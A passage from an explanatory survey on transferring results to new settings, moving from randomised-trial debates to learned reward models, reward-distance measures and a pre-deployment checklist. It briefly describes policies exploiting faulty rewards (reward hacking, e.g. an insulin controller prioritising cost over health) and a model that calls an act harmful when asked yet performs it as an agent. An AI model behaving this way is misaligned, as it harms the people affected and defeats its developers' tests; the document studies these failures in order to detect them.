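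These figures are generous, because a paper passed if it mentioned an issue at all. Peters and colleagues also sent their answers to the papers' lead authors, and changed nine of the 378 after they replied. The lowest figure is the most worrying, because researchers or charities ran more than 60% of the programmes, and the Kenyan case shows how much the organisation in charge can matter. The long-run figure is also low for studies that measured effects an average of 17 months after treatment.

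### What a trial can promise elsewhere

Economists disagree about what to conclude from this record. Deaton and Cartwright (2018) argue in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* that demanding external validity of a trial "expects too much" of it and undervalues what it can contribute. A trial needs few assumptions, so its results can persuade people who distrust the researchers. For the same reason, it doesn't reveal why a treatment worked, which people need to know to apply the result elsewhere. Deaton and Cartwright want trials to be part of a larger body of research that includes theory and other methods.

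*Randomised trials in context* summarises the reasoning behind Cartwright's view. A successful trial is good evidence that the treatment helped some of the participants, but the trial alone does not support the claim that it will help people somewhere else. That claim also needs evidence about what Cartwright calls support factors, the conditions a treatment needs to work. Free textbooks, for instance, may raise test scores only where pupils can read the language they are printed in. A trial in a school where every pupil can read that language would show that the books work there, but not that their effect depends on the language.

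Peters and colleagues describe Cartwright's three conditions for applying a trial's result to a target population. The trial's participants must be representative of that population, the treatment must be delivered in the same way, and introducing it must not change the target's causal structure. The last condition rules out the kind of change that worried Lucas.

Muller (2014), in *Randomised trials for policy*, argues that repeating the trial in more places can't solve the problem without a theory of which conditions might matter. Ten more textbook trials in schools where all the pupils can read the books' language would succeed, but they wouldn't show whether textbooks help in schools where some pupils can't. Muller also finds it incoherent for economists to insist on formal proof that a treatment caused an effect in the trial but judge by intuition whether the effect will occur elsewhere.

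Deaton and Cartwright add a statistical objection. The benefits of some programmes may be very uneven, as when a few talented borrowers do extremely well with small loans and most gain little. They simulated trials of a treatment whose effects were this uneven but averaged zero. Standard tests should give false positives in about 5% of such trials, but they gave them in 14% of trials with 25 people in each arm and 6% of those with 500. Effects are likely to be similarly uneven in similar places, so repeating a trial there can produce another false positive.

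John List disagrees. In *Non Est Disputandum de Generalizability*, List complains that some critics treat the question of generalising as beyond dispute, and that their arguments discourage researchers from even starting work in a new setting. List proposes placing a burden of proof on authors, so that every study reports how it selected its participants, how many dropped out, how natural the task and setting were, and what would happen at a larger scale.

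Both sides accept that a result doesn't automatically apply elsewhere, but they disagree about what would justify applying it. List's four items mostly describe the study, so an author can report them without knowing where readers will use the result. Support factors have to be present in the target setting, which no description of the source setting can establish. The logic of selection diagrams supports Deaton and Cartwright on this point, because leaving out a selection node is a claim about both settings.

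List's argument is stronger on practical grounds. Requiring knowledge of everything relevant about the target would lead to the extrapolator's circle, and officials have to make decisions in the meantime. Readers can't start looking for support factors if a paper omits how the programme was delivered, as four fifths of the papers in the review did. Better reports from the source would help readers ask the right questions about the target, though they wouldn't provide the answers.

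### From lotteries to learned rewards

None of these economists studied reward models, so any lesson for learned rewards is an inference from their results. Like tests of reward models, the lottery study suggests that accuracy in the source is weak evidence of accuracy in the target. The methods that were more accurate within a group had much larger errors in the worst transfers, and this difference appeared only when the cases changed.

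Expected utility and prospect theory succeeded because researchers already knew roughly how people trade off money and probability. No comparable theory describes what people want from an essay or an answer to a medical question, so that success doesn't show that a simple reward with few parameters is safer for judging text. The comparison with random forests is also unfair to modern reward models, because a random forest trained on one group is fitted only to that group's data, while a reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a vast amount of text, some of it about what people value.

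The results on policy effects suggest that developers should record the traits of individual judges and also the instructions, the pay, the language and the company that recruits the judges. The last four are characteristics of a whole dataset, like the national conditions that mattered most in the census study, so a developer with a million comparisons from one dataset has only one observation of each. Existing datasets may also have site-selection bias if developers first collect comparisons where judges are easy to recruit and tasks are easy to judge.

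A developer with comparisons from ten countries could use the method of Andrews and colleagues directly. Training a reward model on each country's comparisons and testing it on each of the others would give 90 errors. The interval between the 5th and 95th percentiles of those errors would cover the error in a randomly chosen eleventh country with a probability of at least 0.9 × 9/11, or about 74%. That guarantee would hold for answers gathered in the same way as before, but not for the answers of a policy trained against the reward model, because those are not a random draw from any collection of past datasets.

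## Testing a learned objective before it is used in a new setting

A developer with data from only one or two settings can't calculate forecast intervals like those of Andrews and colleagues, and needs another way to test a learned objective. The usual test is to train a policy on the learned reward and see whether it behaves well. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a policy may behave badly because its training failed, even though the reward was right, or behave well even though the reward is wrong. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the machine has learned that C is better than B. The agent still goes to A, as the user wants. If it can't reach A in the target setting, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

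### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the learned reward with the true one directly. Such a comparison should ignore differences that never affect behaviour, such as potential shaping and the scale of the reward. Their measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes shaping by replacing each reward R(s,a,s') with

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')],

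where S and S' are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently. In the bridge example, shaping added 90 to the reward for entering the bridge and subtracted 100 from the reward for leaving it. The first term in the brackets is 0.9 times the average reward for moves out of the state just entered. For the bridge that average is 100 lower, so the term cancels the 90. The second term restores the 100 on the next move, and the third removes a leftover constant.

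EPIC then takes a sample of transitions, calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation, 0.71 for no correlation and 1 for a perfect negative correlation.

The formula for EPIC distance doesn't use the dynamics, so one distance applies to every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. Gleave and colleagues prove that regret in any of these environments is at most 16K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖₂ is the size of the true reward and γ is the discount factor. K is the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy makes a transition and how often that transition appears in the sample. With 20 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.9, a uniform sample guarantees only that K is at most 2,000, so the limit on regret could be as high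 as 320,000 times ‖R‖₂D. The theorem shows that regret approaches zero as the distance does, but the limit would rarely be low enough to justify trusting an actual learned reward.

Ignoring the dynamics also weakens EPIC, because its averages then include moves that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward has had no data on such moves, so its values for them are arbitrary. Wulfe and colleagues measured the effect in two simulated tasks, steering between bouncing balls and reaching a target with a robot arm. Their alternative measure, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the dynamics to sample plausible next states.

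| Task and reward | EPIC distance from true reward | DARD distance | True return of a policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls: right for possible moves, random for impossible ones | 0.642 | 0.000 | 12.2 |
| Balls: learned from numerical scores | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Balls: learned from comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Arm: learned from numerical scores | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Arm: learned from comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

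EPIC put the reward in the first row far from the truth, although that reward was correct for every move an agent could make. In the arm task, EPIC put the reward learned from comparisons slightly closer to the truth, although a policy trained on that reward earned less than half as much. DARD ranked the learned rewards correctly in both tasks, but the small gap between its scores in the arm task did little to indicate how much performance would differ. Wulfe and colleagues recommend DARD when the dynamics are unlikely to change much between learning and use, which a firm moving its cars to a new city can't assume.

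### STARC and worst-case regret

Neither EPIC nor DARD removes successor redistribution, so both can separate rewards that rank all policies identically in a given environment. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, designed a family of distances that treats such rewards as equal. (The name is short for Standardised Reward Comparison, and Skalse and Abate later used these distances in their impossibility theorems.) The calculation has three steps:

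1. Canonicalise: convert each reward into a standard form shared by all rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping and successor redistribution. One way is to pick any fixed policy π and calculate E[R(s,a,S') − V(s) + γV(S')], where V is the value of following π and the average runs over the action's possible next states S'.
2. Normalise: divide the result by its size, so that doubling a reward makes no difference.
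3. Measure: calculate the distance between the two results. Half the straight-line distance gives a scale from 0 to 1.

In the taxi junction example, the steps compare the true reward with the faulty one, which sets the penalty for a hard turn at 4 instead of 1. Suppose π chooses each route half the time. Since there is only one choice, the first step just subtracts the average value of the two routes.

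| City and reward | Value of main road, side streets | Canonicalised | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, true | −7, −10 | 1.5, −1.5 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Source, learned | −7, −13 | 3, −3 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Target, true | −12, −10 | −1, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Target, learned | −12, −13 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.71, −0.71 |

The distance between the true and learned rewards is 0 in the source city and 1, the maximum, in the target.

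Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. Suppose an optimiser replaces one policy with another that scores at least as high under the learned reward. The loss in true reward is at most U × d times the range of true values, where d is the STARC distance and the range is the best policy's true value minus the worst policy's. Some replacement of this kind always loses at least L × d times that range. U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment and the version of the distance, but not on the rewards. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for the worst-case loss to be small relative to the range. In the target city the range is 2, and a car that switches from the side streets to the main road loses the full 2.

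No measure that ignores the dynamics could provide a lower limit of this kind. Gleave and colleagues note that if actions did not affect what happens next, every policy would be equally good, so even a badly wrong reward would do no harm.

In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. In larger environments, these distances must be estimated, and the estimates can be poor. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of itself at 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the true distance is 0. Their estimate for the exact opposite reward was 1.71. The estimates ranked the two rewards correctly, but a developer who took the 0.90 literally would have rejected a reward equivalent to the original.

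A shortage of sampled transitions causes further errors. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) describe an agent that moves one square at a time on a grid of 100 squares. It can make fewer than 400 different transitions, but comparing all pairs of squares involves at least 10,000. They argue that EPIC and DARD become unreliable when most transitions are missing, and that STARC distances take too much computation in large environments because they require value functions. Their own measure adds more averages to EPIC's adjustment to make it work better with whatever transitions the sample contains.

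All these distances compare the learned reward with a reference, and outside benchmarks nobody has the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a substitute on a large set of human judgements. If the substitute is within ε of the true reward, a learned reward's distance from the true reward is at most ε plus its distance from the substitute. They also suggest training reward models by several methods and trusting the largest group that agree. But models trained on the same data can share a mistake. If every smooth ride in the source city is slow, several methods could all produce models that reward slowness.

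STARC and DARD also require the environment's dynamics. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be optimised. A developer can do this if it has a simulator of the target or can collect transitions there. A good score calculated with the source's dynamics guarantees nothing about the target, as the junction shows.

### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

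A developer without a reference reward can at least check that the learned reward works for more than one policy. The reward is often learned from people's comparisons of a policy's behaviour while that policy trains, so the two develop together. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze rewards learned this way, trained new policies on them from scratch, and scored those policies with the true reward.

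The new policies often did badly even when the original had done well. In the half-cheetah running task, McKinney and colleagues varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. More training made the original policy better and the new ones worse, probably because a well-trained policy produces mostly good runs, so the comparisons include few of the clumsy movements a new policy starts with. This is a failure of positivity, even though the environment and its dynamics haven't changed.

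In another task, agents earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original policies seldom entered the other room, so the data put little constraint on the learned reward there, and single networks sometimes gave that room very high scores. Some of the new policies did better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original. Averaging helped because networks tend to make different mistakes where they have no data.

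Retraining worked better in a later study, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), which started with handwritten rewards that led to bad behaviour. For example, a reward for a system that gives insulin to a diabetic patient put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health. The method compares the resulting policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy and learns a correction to the reward from simulated preferences. Policies trained on the corrected rewards came close to the best possible performance in controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions and giving insulin.

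The researchers then continued training for longer than they had during the repair. Performance held up in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task, but it eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This advice only helps a developer who controls how the reward is used. Anyone who passes a reward on to others, or expects to use stronger algorithms later, should run the retraining test for longer than any planned use.

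Retraining in the source environment can't detect an error like the one about states B and C, because the agent still has access to A. Retraining in a simulator that varies the dynamics may detect it. If the taxi firm retrained a car at a range of jam rates, the car with the faulty reward would switch to the side streets at a jam rate of 70% instead of 40%. Passengers who compared the two routes at a jam rate of 60% could tell the firm that the car had chosen the worse one.

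### What known behaviour rules out

Sometimes a developer can't simulate the new setting or predict exactly what an agent will do there, but can still rule out some behaviours. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an agent's behaviour in known settings narrows down what it could do in a new one. They assume the agent chooses whatever it expects to give the highest utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the known settings. They also assume an observer who knows the agent's utility and has all the data from those settings, but doesn't know what causal model the agent uses to predict effects elsewhere.

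Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The table shows the share of all patients who have each outcome under each treatment.

| | Good blood pressure, recovers | Good blood pressure, does not recover | Poor blood pressure, recovers | Poor blood pressure, does not recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Treatment 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

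Treatment 1 helps 60% of patients and treatment 2 helps 40%, so the AI chooses treatment 1. If its next patients also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure, the results stay the same for the 40% who would have had good blood pressure anyway. Treatment 1 helps all of that group, and treatment 2 helps half of it. Nobody has observed how the other 60% respond to either treatment with good blood pressure, so each treatment could help anywhere from none to all of them. Overall, treatment 1 could help between 40% and 100% of patients, and treatment 2 between 20% and 80%.

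Treatment 1's advantage is between −40 and +80 percentage points. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that fit the data perfectly, one in which treatment 1 is better under the new drug and one in which treatment 2 is. An observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so can't rule out either treatment as the AI's choice.

The observer could rule out a choice if the new condition were common in the old data. Suppose 80% of patients already had good blood pressure, and of these, all recovered with treatment 1 and half with treatment 2. With the new drug, at least 80% of all patients would recover with treatment 1 and at most 40% + 20% = 60% with treatment 2, so the AI would choose treatment 1 however the other 20% responded.

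Calculating such a range when no transport formula gives an exact answer is called partial transportability. Bellot and colleagues trace the approach to work by Robins, Manski and Pearl between 1989 and 1999. They don't apply it to learned rewards, but similar reasoning would help the taxi firm. From the source data, the firm knows only that 0.9c + 0.1j = −7, where c is the reward for a clear run and j the reward for a jam. Suppose it has independent evidence that j lies between −20 and −13. At the target's jam rate of 60%, the main road is then worth between −14.2 and −10.3. That whole range is below the −10 for the side streets, so the firm can tell that the side streets are better without knowing j exactly.

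The ranges widen quickly when the assumptions weaken. In the medical example, the lower limit on treatment 1's advantage depends on what the observer knows:

| What the observer can assume | Lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 |
|---|---|
| The AI predicts the known setting perfectly and pursues the measured outcome | −40 points |
| Its predictions may be slightly wrong (by up to 0.1 in total variation distance) | −55 points |
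| It pursues its own idea of health, which is met in at least 90% of the cases where the measured outcome is good | −64 points |
| Its idea of health may have nothing to do with the measured outcome | −100 points |

The observer must also know what will change. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, no amount of data on its past behaviour rules out any decision. Data from several known settings can narrow the range of possible decisions. But with a learned objective, the main uncertainty is often what the agent is pursuing, and the bounds are useless in that case, as the last row shows.

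### Asking the model

A developer could also test a language model by describing a situation and asking what would be right. But the answer may not predict what the model does. For example, a model could answer that an act is harmful when asked about it separately, yet carry it out when working as an agent.

A model might judge an action harmful when asked about it, but take that action while working on a task. It might not consider harm while it is working, or it might consider harm but give more weight to finishing the task. Reminders might help in the first case but not in the second. In either case, a developer who tested only the model's answers would wrongly conclude that its objective was sound. A fairer test presents the same situation both as a question and as a task, and counts how often the model's actions contradict its judgement.

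Developers are most likely to need a model's answers on matters they can't measure, where even answers that seem honest are hard to validate. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather using a station's instruments. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. Developers who have readings from a second station can see whether the AI is estimating the wind or just repeating the gauge's reading. But if no instrument records sunshine, they can't check its answers about sunshine in the same way. Correct answers about wind are then only indirect evidence that its answers about sunshine are honest.

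### A checklist

The checklist below starts with assumptions that a developer can test before collecting any data from the new setting. If one fails, there is little point in running the later tests until the developer has corrected the problem. Passing a test doesn't prove an assumption, since the next case could still refute it.

The first assumption almost always fails if taken strictly. Skalse and Abate note that real human data differ visibly from data generated with the standard models of demonstrators, so the developer has to judge whether the mismatch is large enough to change a decision in the target. In the last column, "No" marks the assumptions that no data from the source can test.

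| | Assumption | Test that could refute it | Can source data test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People choose in the way the learning method assumes | Predict choices held back from training; repeat some questions and vary what is at stake | Yes |
| 2 | The data settle every part of the reward that affects decisions in the target | Look for another reward that fits equally well but leads to a different decision under the target's dynamics | Yes, given the target's dynamics |
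| 3 | The reward works for new policies and stronger optimisation | Train new policies on the frozen reward for longer than planned, and have people judge the results | Yes, with new judgements |
| 4 | The agent has learned the intended goal | Use cases in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes require different actions | Only if the source contains such cases |
| 5 | The model acts on its stated judgements | Present the same situations as questions and as tasks | Yes, for situations found in the source |
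| 6 | The source data cover the cases that matter in the target | Collect unlabelled cases from the target and look for kinds that are rare or missing in the source | No |
| 7 | The agent plans with the right dynamics | Measure how often each outcome follows each action in the target | No |
| 8 | People in the target want what people in the source wanted | Ask people in the target to judge some of the same comparisons | No |
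| 9 | People's choices in a test match what they want in real use | Follow users in the target and compare their later satisfaction with the reward model's scores | No |
| 10 | Using the policy does not change the setting | Introduce it in stages and repeat tests 6 to 9 at each stage | No |
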